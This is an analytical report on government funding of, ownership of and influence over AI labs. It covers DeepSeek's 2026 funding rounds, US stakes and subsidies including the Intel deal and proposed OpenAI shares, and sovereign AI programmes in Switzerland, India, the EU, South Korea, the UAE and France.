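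DeepSeek nevertheless kept working with Huawei. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei on V4 and reportedly adapted the model to Ascend chips. DeepSeek also used Nvidia chips to train V4, so the switch was only partial. Political pressure could get DeepSeek to try Huawei's hardware, but the hardware was still not good enough for every task.

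### The state investments of 2026

DeepSeek changed its mind about outside capital in the spring of 2026 because it needed more compute and wanted to improve employees' benefits. It has not announced the terms of either funding round. The company registry lists the new shareholders, but the amounts and most of the terms come from press reports and from filings by listed companies that invested indirectly.

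| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| New shareholders registered | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Reported amount | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Implied value of DeepSeek | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2 percent | About 27 percent |
| National AI fund's contribution | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

In DeepSeek's first funding round, the national AI fund bought 0.28 percent of the company, according to the registry details in 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, that stake would cost 980 million yuan, which is consistent with the reported 1 billion.

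The national AI fund got better terms than other investors. 智东西, citing The Information, reports that everyone else had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The fund holds its shares directly, so it has a place on the shareholder register, which even Tencent did not get, but it has very few votes. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) explains that leading the round also helped Liang keep control.

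State money became much more important in the second round. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through, partly because the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in four months. The larger state-backed investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the brokerage Citic Securities. Yicai Global lists China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity as the joint third-largest contributors, each with about 7.7 percent of the investment vehicle, or roughly 8 billion yuan. Across both rounds, state investors provided about 19 percent of the money.

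In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) found from registry records that a company 99 percent owned by Liang manages the second-round vehicle. The national AI fund is not listed among the vehicle's partners, so it probably invested directly again. After dilution, the fund's two investments would give it about 0.4 percent of DeepSeek.

Investors had little bargaining power. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted them, gave them little information and refused almost all requests for different terms. DeepSeek also turned some away, a year and a half after provincial officials had begun screening its potential investors. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

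DeepSeek and the government could still have private understandings. The registry records ownership, so it would not show a promise to use Huawei chips or to consult officials before releasing a model. The available evidence shows a small direct state holding and no known golden share, but not how often Liang consults Beijing.

### Rival readings

Chinese officials did not choose who led DeepSeek or what it built, as they would in a command system, though some observers see such a system behind the private ownership of China's AI firms. The evidence for that view is strongest on chips, foreign capital and travel, where officials have told firms what to do or appear to have done so. Even informal requests are hard to refuse because the firms, like American labs, depend on the government.

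On another reading, China has a market under political limits. Founders choose the research and compete for staff and customers, while the state limits foreign ties, content and hardware. This fits DeepSeek's origin and its hard bargaining with investors. It also fits the crackdown, since private companies grew huge before the government abruptly changed what it would tolerate. However, this reading doesn't account for the capital, compute and customers that the state also supplies.

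Zhang describes a variation called "platform state capitalism", in which the government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they interact and makes it hard for them to leave, much as a large technology company manages its platform. On this account, Beijing invested in DeepSeek to connect it more closely with Chinese chipmakers, so that a popular model would create demand for their chips. Zhang concludes that outsiders should not dismiss the investment as another inefficient subsidy.

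Zhang wrote before the investment was complete, and later evidence only partly supports the argument. DeepSeek works with Huawei, and the second-round investors include telecom and chip companies that could become partners. But DeepSeek and Huawei began collaborating before the national AI fund invested, so the money cannot have started the collaboration. A holding of about 0.4 percent seems too small to align a lab's products with national strategy, unless the investment is mainly a sign of political approval.

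A fourth view emphasises local experiment. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described how Chinese localities often try policies first, and the central government then adopts and spreads those that work. AI Plus allows for this with pilot sites and tolerance for failed trials. DeepSeek is a looser example. It chose to publish its model weights, and seven months after R1, the State Council made open source a prominent part of AI Plus. Beijing had endorsed open-source software before DeepSeek existed, so the company probably strengthened an existing policy rather than inspiring a new one.

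The market reading best explains how DeepSeek arose, and the command reading best explains the travel limits and the pressure over chips. The state largely ignored DeepSeek when the lab was small, then became closely involved once the lab was strategically valuable. Other Chinese labs have different histories, and some, such as Zhipu, took state money much earlier.

### Why diffusion is hard to order

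The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a technology like electricity or AI by spreading it through the whole economy, and that inventing it first matters less. This spread takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers and on close links between researchers and the businesses that could use their work. Ding's earlier research found that China ranked far lower on measures of diffusion than of innovation.

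AI Plus is harder to carry out than building a chip factory. A ministry can pay for a factory and check that it exists, but useful adoption requires millions of managers to reorganise work they understand better than any ministry does. An official can meet a 90 percent target by counting every phone with an AI assistant, whether or not the assistant makes anyone more productive. Local governments and hospitals rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, which showed how quickly Chinese institutions respond to a political signal but showed little about how much they used the models.

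The state can still help by training engineers, buying AI for public services and setting technical standards. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a firm can download a free model without waiting for new wiring. If Chinese companies do adopt AI quickly, cheap open models and strong competition may have contributed as much as the official target.

### What one country can show

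DeepSeek shows that a leading Chinese lab does not have to begin as a state project. Its funding rounds also show that a founder can take billions of yuan of state money without giving state investors formal control.

The Chinese case cannot show whether the labs would have done better with more or less state direction, because Beijing's policies changed during the same period as the pandemic and American export controls. A stronger test within China would compare similar start-ups over time in cities with and without compute vouchers, including those that failed.

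## The US government as customer, funder and shareholder

American AI labs get most of their money from private investors and customers. They also depend on chip factories that the federal government subsidises, power projects it helps to finance and export licences it grants. Since 2025, the government has increasingly asked for shares or a cut of sales in return.

The US government is still a small direct customer of the AI labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the full $200 million would have added about 1.5 percent. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. At those prices, the labs were presumably seeking later contracts and political goodwill.

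### Chips, land and power

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC won a grant of up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona, which now make AI chips for Nvidia. A separate tax credit may be worth more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 percent of what a company invests in a chip factory, so $20 billion of qualifying spending earns a credit of $7 billion.

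The government also offers land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, a former Manhattan Project site, for AI data centres and the power plants to run them. Private developers would pay for the construction. The same month, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. In November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years.

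These sums are small next to private investment. The CHIPS grants, spread over several years, come to less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. But the firms rely on the state for more than money, because they also need permits and grid connections that they can't get elsewhere.

### Why Stargate is a private venture

In January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The plan included no federal money, although announcing it at the White House made it look like a government programme. The initial investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, a technology fund created by the government of Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi's was therefore the only government with a financial interest in Stargate at its launch. SoftBank took responsibility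 for the finance and OpenAI for operations.

Builders had been working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024. Trump promised to help the companies get electricity, using emergency powers if necessary. This help could be valuable, but the companies still chose what to build and would bear the losses if demand for AI was lower than expected.

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the borrowing behind the company's data centres. Friar soon withdrew the remark, Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. A guarantee would have given OpenAI the soft budget constraint that Kornai described in state enterprises. A few weeks earlier, however, the company had asked the government to extend the 35 percent chip tax credit to AI data centres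 and servers.

### The Genesis Mission and research money

The Genesis Mission is much closer to a state project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments in one system, and apply AI to fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

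The Department of Energy sets the scientific goals but relies on private firms for much of the technology. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. It had already arranged for Nvidia and Oracle to help build a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The companies provide capital and equipment, the government provides the site, and both use the computing power.

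The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission could not fund it, because only Congress can appropriate money. The Department of Energy announced about $320 million for the mission's early work, less than Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in an average day of 2026. Genesis is a large government scientific programme that uses AI, and it gives the AI labs a prestigious customer with unusual data. It does not merge the labs or take over the training of frontier models.

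Other federal research money mostly reaches universities. Civilian agencies spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research, and the National Science Foundation funds a network of AI institutes at about $20 million each over five years. This funding helps labs indirectly by training researchers they later hire. It is also vulnerable to politics, as when the White House proposed cutting the foundation's whole budget by more than half for 2026, though Congress refused most of the cut.

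### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China in exchange for export licences that the administration had been withholding. This was a new kind of bargain. Governments normally decide whether to grant an export licence based on whether the sale is safe, and a payment doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

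The deal also had legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging to consider an export licence. Later that month, Nvidia said that the government had not yet published a rule for collecting the money. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese firms from buying the chips.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The administration then structured the payment as an import tariff rather than an export tax. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and rules issued in January 2026 require chips bound for China to pass through the United States first for testing, where a new 25 percent tariff applies on arrival.

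The government would receive $2.5 billion on $10 billion worth of taxed chips. By late February 2026, however, Nvidia had reported no revenue from H200 sales to China. The arrangement matters more as a precedent than as a source of revenue, because it gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

### From grants to shares

The US government has owned large stakes in companies before, usually after a rescue. It took about 61 percent of the bankrupt carmaker General Motors in 2009 and sold its last shares in 2013 at a loss. The stakes it has acquired since 2025 are in companies that were operating normally.

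| Company | Date | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | June 2025 | Approval of a Japanese takeover | One golden share, with vetoes over moving production abroad and other decisions |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | July 2025 | $400 million and a guaranteed minimum price | Rights to about 15 percent |
| Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion | 9.9 percent, and a conditional right to buy more |
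| xLight (lasers for chipmaking) | December 2025 | Up to $150 million | A stake of undisclosed size |
| IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other quantum computing firms | May 2026 | $2.013 billion | Shares, reportedly including 1 percent of GlobalFoundries |

The figures for the quantum companies come from Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

The Intel deal is the most useful guide to what a holding in an AI lab might involve, because its terms are public. The government put in no new money. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the stock market regulator, $5.7 billion came from a CHIPS Act grant and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the government. Intel had expected both sums as grants, but now had to give as many as 433 million shares for them, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. In return, it would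 get much of the money sooner, and the Commerce Department released it from most of the grant's conditions.

The holding gives the government little formal control. When Intel announced the deal, it described the stake as passive, with no board seat or special right to information. The Commerce Department must vote with Intel's board on most matters, but it may vote freely on a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement. The department can also buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. That gives Intel's managers a reason not to sell the factories, though the government cannot veto a sale.

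Intel also warned its shareholders about the deal. The government would have large powers over the company as both regulator and owner, and other firms might hesitate to merge or partner with Intel. Foreign governments might apply subsidy laws to Intel, which earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad. A court or a later administration might find the deal unlawful.

The government's investment in Intel has done well financially so far. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent since the purchase, during a broad rally in chip stocks. If the government had received all its shares by then, they would have been worth more than $40 billion. But one lucky or well-timed purchase is weak evidence that officials can pick investments, and the gain doesn't show that government ownership improved Intel's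 chips.

### Proposals for a public stake in the labs

The idea of extending this approach to AI labs became public in June 2026. Trump confirmed that officials were discussing it and spoke of arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". The returns might fund a dividend for households. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

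Days before Trump's remarks, Senator Sanders announced a much larger plan for half-ownership of the largest AI companies, which became a bill the same month. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on these companies, payable in stock. Newsday reports that a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares and use their votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman met Sanders soon after the announcement.

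On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5 percent stake. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to American Companies' *OpenAI Offers US Government $42 Billion Equity Stake*, which relayed the report. Altman had pitched the idea to Trump and to the commerce and treasury secretaries. OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that none had indicated it would.

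No agreement had become public by early December 2026. The companies have made their own plans instead. In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut. The fund would be a limited-liability company inside Anthropic, which would give Anthropic more control over it than over a conventional charity (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). It was still a plan in late November (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

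Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not say whether it would distribute shares.

| Plan | Size | Who would hold the shares | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent of the largest AI companies | An independent federal commission | Not passed |
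| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent of OpenAI, ideally of other labs too | A public fund or household accounts | No agreement announced |
| Anthropic's fund | 5 percent of Anthropic | A company inside Anthropic | Planned |

Anthropic's plan is similar in size to OpenAI's, but it would give the state no money or votes, and Anthropic would decide who benefits. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of trying to win public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

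### What 5 percent of OpenAI would give the government

A shareholder receives a dividend only if the board decides to pay one, and fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay households. Sanders assumes that a $7 trillion fund could pay out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. At the same rate, $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares would pay about $6 a person. Adding 5 percent of Anthropic, with the company valued at $1.5 trillion, would raise this to about $17.

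The payments could grow if the labs' values rose. But OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and issuing new shares would reduce existing shareholders' percentages. If new shares made up a tenth of the company after the sale, a 5 percent holding would fall to 4.5 percent unless the government had negotiated protection against dilution.

A shareholder with 5 percent of a company can't win an ordinary shareholder vote alone. At OpenAI, such a shareholder would have even less influence over the board, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint the directors. But it could sue if the directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit they have promised to pursue. OpenAI is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and Delaware law gives that right to holders of at least 2 percent of such a company.

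The terms of a government stake in OpenAI would matter more than its size. Chinese state bodies have gained board seats with golden shares of about 1 percent, and Washington's single share in U.S. Steel carries vetoes that its 9.9 percent of Intel does not. An agreement could include a veto over moving data centres abroad, or require the government to vote with the board. The July reports describe no such terms. Contractual limits on the government might be hard to enforce, since Intel warned that Washington has legal defences that an ordinary investor lacks.

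The shares would give the government a financial reason to protect OpenAI's value while it was deciding what OpenAI could release. If a restriction on a new model cut the company's value by 10 percent, the government's holding would lose about $4.3 billion. Officials might still impose the restriction, but rivals and the public would have grounds to doubt whatever they decided.

The Intel deal already makes the Commerce Department a shareholder in a chipmaker while it administers export controls on chips. The department also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. If it held shares in OpenAI too, it could be assessing a model whose success would increase the value of those shares.

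The government already gains from a lab's success through the 21 percent tax on corporate profits, so the conflict is not entirely new. But that tax applies to every profitable company, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic or Google. Equal stakes in all the labs would remove most of that bias, but the government would then profit from regulating the whole industry leniently. Holding the shares in household accounts would keep them out of officials' hands, although voters who owned them might also dislike rules that lowered their value.

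### Sharing the gains or buying favour

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone. His summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cites Altman's similar description of how AI models are trained. This argument supports giving the public something, but it doesn't establish how much, or why Americans should receive it when the training data came from people all over the world.

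OpenAI argues, more practically, that if AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, shares would make up some of the loss for people without investments. The model for the fund is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. But Alaska's fund spreads its money across thousands of investments, while a fund that held mainly AI shares would lose value in an AI slump. The government would also be regulating the companies that the fund's payments depended on.

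One investor who had backed both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Such a gift could make commercial sense. If a government restriction would halve OpenAI's value, reducing its likelihood by 10 percentage points would save shareholders 5 percent of the company's value on average, which is what a 5 percent gift would cost them. They would gain if the gift reduced the risk by more than that.

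The opposing charge is that the government coerces companies into giving it shares. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) noted that the offer came to light only a week after OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A company in that position might offer shares because it feared what would happen otherwise. Intel's deal had a similar background. Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, then praised Tan after a meeting and announced the government's purchase within about two weeks.

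The timing fits OpenAI's case less well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that Altman first raised the idea in 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6. That suggests OpenAI didn't come up with the offer under pressure that summer, although the pressure may have made it more eager for a deal. Outsiders can't tell how freely it was acting.

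The CHIPS Act gave the administration a basis for the Intel deal, but taking stakes in the labs would probably require a new law. Analysts quoted by The Center Square warn that Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would also face a challenge under the Constitution's takings clause, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. A 5 percent gift would be much less likely to drive companies away, since a lab that disliked the terms could decline.

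Taxing the companies would avoid several of these problems. Congress could raise the tax on their profits or charge for each token their models produce, and spend the money on payments to households. The government would own no shares, and every lab would face the same rule. But a profit tax would raise little while labs were still losing money, whereas shares rise in value as soon as investors expect future profits. A token tax would bring in money at once but make AI more expensive for the households it was meant to help.

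## Public and mixed AI programmes in other countries

Most governments have no frontier lab in their own country to regulate or buy a stake in. Many have instead started sovereign AI programmes to keep models, infrastructure or data under domestic control.

### What governments mean by sovereign AI

Chavez describes concern about language and culture as the most common reason governments want domestic control of AI. In 2023, for example, a model from Taiwan's national academy gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's national day, probably partly because of training data from China. Governments also fear that a foreign supplier will raise prices or cut them off, and they hope to attract investment and gain a say in international rules.

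These aims require different amounts of control. A small model trained on Taiwanese text can correctly identify Taiwan's National Day even if it runs on American chips. Protecting against a cut-off is harder, because a foreign company can close a cloud account or withdraw access to a model overnight. It can't recall weights already downloaded, and chips in a local data centre normally keep working, though their owner may be unable to buy more.

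Almost every programme depends on American chips. Of the seven national model projects that Chavez listed in 2024, six used Nvidia chips and only Japan's Fugaku-LLM used a domestic processor, made by Fujitsu. The five programmes below differ mainly in how much else they leave to foreigners or private firms.

| Programme | Owner of the compute | Who trains the models | Public money | Delivered by late 2026 | Best model against the frontier |
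|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The state | Two public universities | 20 million francs for 2025–28, plus a supercomputer costing about 100 million | Apertus, with open weights and data | Similar to an open model of 2024 |
| India | Private firms | Start-ups and universities | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years | Several models, compute for 237 projects | Below South Korea's best |
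| European Union | Public bodies now, private consortia later | Universities and companies | €1 billion of EU money committed to gigafactories | 19 AI factories chosen, no gigafactory | Below South Korea's best |
| South Korea | The government and companies | Competing private teams | About 120 billion won of compute in late 2026, 4.7 trillion won planned | Four models in the second round | Tenth worldwide in August 2026 |
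| United Arab Emirates | G42 and American partners | State research institutes | No published total | Falcon and K2 models, part of a large data-centre campus | Below South Korea's best |

### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland kept the most control. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

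The developers published the training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check how they made the model. They excluded websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their text, even if the owners objected only after the text had been collected. About 40 percent of the training data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1, an open model Meta had released 14 months earlier, in the developers' own tests of general language ability. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. Apertus achieved its aim of being a model that researchers and public bodies could inspect and lawfully use, but a Swiss company that wants the most capable assistant still has to buy a foreign one.

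### Public money for private compute in India and Europe

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. The mission includes a scheme for renting out private companies' chips at a discount. Fourteen companies have won bids to supply the scheme with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The mission therefore has a choice of suppliers, but all five chipmakers are American.

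By August 2026 Indian officials had approved about 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects and chosen 20 proposals for domestic models, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists some of the resulting models, including a speech model from Gnani.AI and two language models from the start-up Sarvam, the larger with 105 billion parameters. Spreading compute this widely helps many researchers and small firms, but leaves no one with enough to train a frontier model.

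The Indian government may also get shares in the AI startup Sarvam in return for subsidising its compute. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan to convert the subsidy into 1 to 2 percent of the company, which would be worth $15 million to $30 million at its $1.5 billion valuation.

The subsidy gives the government little say over what Sarvam sells. In November 2026 the company announced a service for running other developers' open models, including Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan (2026) accept that a company with public support should be accountable for this decision, but they mainly blame a policy that selects champions without building an industry around them. The decision makes commercial sense, since customers want good models wherever they come from.

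The European Union has AI factories, which are centres built around public supercomputers where start-ups and researchers can get compute cheaply or for free. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU also plans gigafactories, which would be several times larger and which private consortia would own and run. It opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026.

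Most of the funding announced for the EU's AI gigafactories is still only hoped for. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU aims to raise more than €10 billion of public money and expects another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the EU itself has committed only about €1 billion so far.

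Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU would promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory was running, rather than pay for its construction. The EU's purchases could equal up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states would have to promise at least as much. If the EU promised the full €170 million for every €1 billion of equipment and the states only matched it, the consortium would have to earn the other €660 million, and any profit, from other customers.

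This protects taxpayers, because they pay for purchases only if the gigafactory opens. The United States used the same method when it ordered Pfizer's vaccine in advance. But the rules allow American cloud companies to be the other large customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that Europe wants to reduce these companies' dominance.

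Relying on a few big customers may be better than building ahead of demand, which can leave data centres unused, as it has in China. Bidders that rely on such customers must also give a timetable for attracting more European ones. Even so, Europe could end up subsidising European data centres in which American firms run American chips.

The EU has put far less into models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies developing open models for European languages, has a budget of about €37 million.

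### South Korea's contest

South Korea tried to choose a national model by competition. In June 2025 the government invited teams to build one from scratch, aiming for 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It gave five teams compute and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, and the AI business of the game company NC. Judges decided that Naver's entry broke the rule on independence because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model. The start-up Motif then joined.

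The second round in August showed how much the outcome depends on the judging. The government eliminated Motif and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG, although Motif had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

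The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. All the benchmarks together were worth 40, and first and last place in that category were 4 points apart. Experts and users awarded the other 60 points, and *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials found Motif's model less usable and less applicable. That concern is reasonable if the aim is a model for Korean industry, but it is hard to reconcile with a target based on the performance of frontier models. Motif asked the ministry to publish detailed scores.

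The three remaining teams each received about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, puts the value at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team.

By autumn the government doubted its plan. Officials said Anthropic's Claude Mythos had changed the competition when it arrived in April, and they announced a separate frontier project to begin in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state would buy 4.7 trillion won of shares, possibly in a new company involving the country's top developers. Most of the money would be spent on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and the companies would have to match the state's investment.

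South Korea is moving from a contest between companies towards something like a centralised project. The contestants told officials that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. They know the technical problem well, but they also have a financial interest, since they would receive the money. The contest also damaged the reputations of eliminated companies, even if their technology was good.

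The minister of science, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants to continue both programmes. He argues that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind, and that many industries need cheap, specialised models. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon objects that American and Chinese models were already improving when the contest began, so the government should have planned for their progress. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says that companies and public bodies would probably abandon the contest's models if the frontier project produced a better one.

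The new project is large for South Korea. It is part of the 21.3 trillion won that President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament to spend on AI and related industries in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 amount, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). But the state's 4.7 trillion won is about 4 percent of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale.

### The Emirati bargain

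The United Arab Emirates uses its money, land and energy to secure a place in the American AI industry. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the country's main AI company, G42. He also chairs MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped finance Stargate. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so Abu Dhabi already holds the kind of shares that Washington has only discussed taking.

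In May 2025 the UAE and US governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. The first phase, for OpenAI and others, will cost $30 billion and use 1 gigawatt. In exchange for advanced chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

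The UAE could get far more compute this way than the other four programmes have. But the US government can refuse licences for later chips, and it has already influenced which countries the UAE may work with. The US also depends on the UAE to some extent, because American labs want Emirati capital and electricity.

Putting data centres on home territory has also exposed them to attack. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later named the new campus as a potential target. Sources told Reuters that officials now planned to spread most of the campus across the country and put some of it underground. G42 said work was going as planned.

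The UAE's own models have received less attention than its data centres. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and released it in 2023, when it was among the best open models. In 2025 a state university and G42 released K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen, although the UAE had promised to cut its AI ties with China. The university later replaced Qwen with its own model.

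### Mistral as a contrast

France's Mistral is a private company. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023 and decide what it builds, but the French state has helped it. The public investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's funding rounds, French officials argued against strict EU rules for models like Mistral's, and President Macron urged people to download its chatbot. The armed forces have also signed an agreement to use its models.

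Private investors provided most of Mistral's funding. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. This was more than the EU has committed to gigafactories so far. Mistral could also change its products quickly without waiting for a ministry evaluation.

However, private ownership has not made Mistral independent of foreign companies. It uses Nvidia chips, its shareholders include American venture capital firms, and MGX is a partner in Mistral's planned data-centre campus near Paris. Customers can download many of Mistral's models and run them on their own machines, which probably protects them from losing access better than Mistral's nationality does.

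### Distance from the frontier

No state-led programme outside the United States and China had reached the frontier by December 2026. South Korea's science ministry described Motif's August model as the best from outside those two countries, but it ranked tenth, with a score of 47 on an index where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 in February. If the scale had not changed since then, Motif's score was at most 82 percent of the leading one, and the three remaining teams were much further from the 95 percent target.

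Compute explains part of the gap. A training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token in the training data. For Apertus, that is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table's figures for the Indian and Korean programmes are based on the assumptions that chips run at 40 percent of full speed and that all of India's are Nvidia H100s.

| Training run or public allocation | Operations | Compared with GPT-4 (2023) |
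|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 times |
| Apertus, 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 times |
| India's approved hours, all 237 projects together | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 times |
| One Korean team's public chips for six months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 times |
| Grok 3, 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁶ | 19 times |

The Korean teams also have their own chips, and developers now get much better models from the same amount of compute than they did in 2023. But American labs benefit from better methods too.

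State leadership did not necessarily cause the gap. Mistral is also below Motif in the ministry's ranking, so a private company with political backing had not reached the frontier either. Both state-led and private developers in these countries lack the capital and compute available in the United States. Google DeepMind does frontier work in London, but its American owner funds it.

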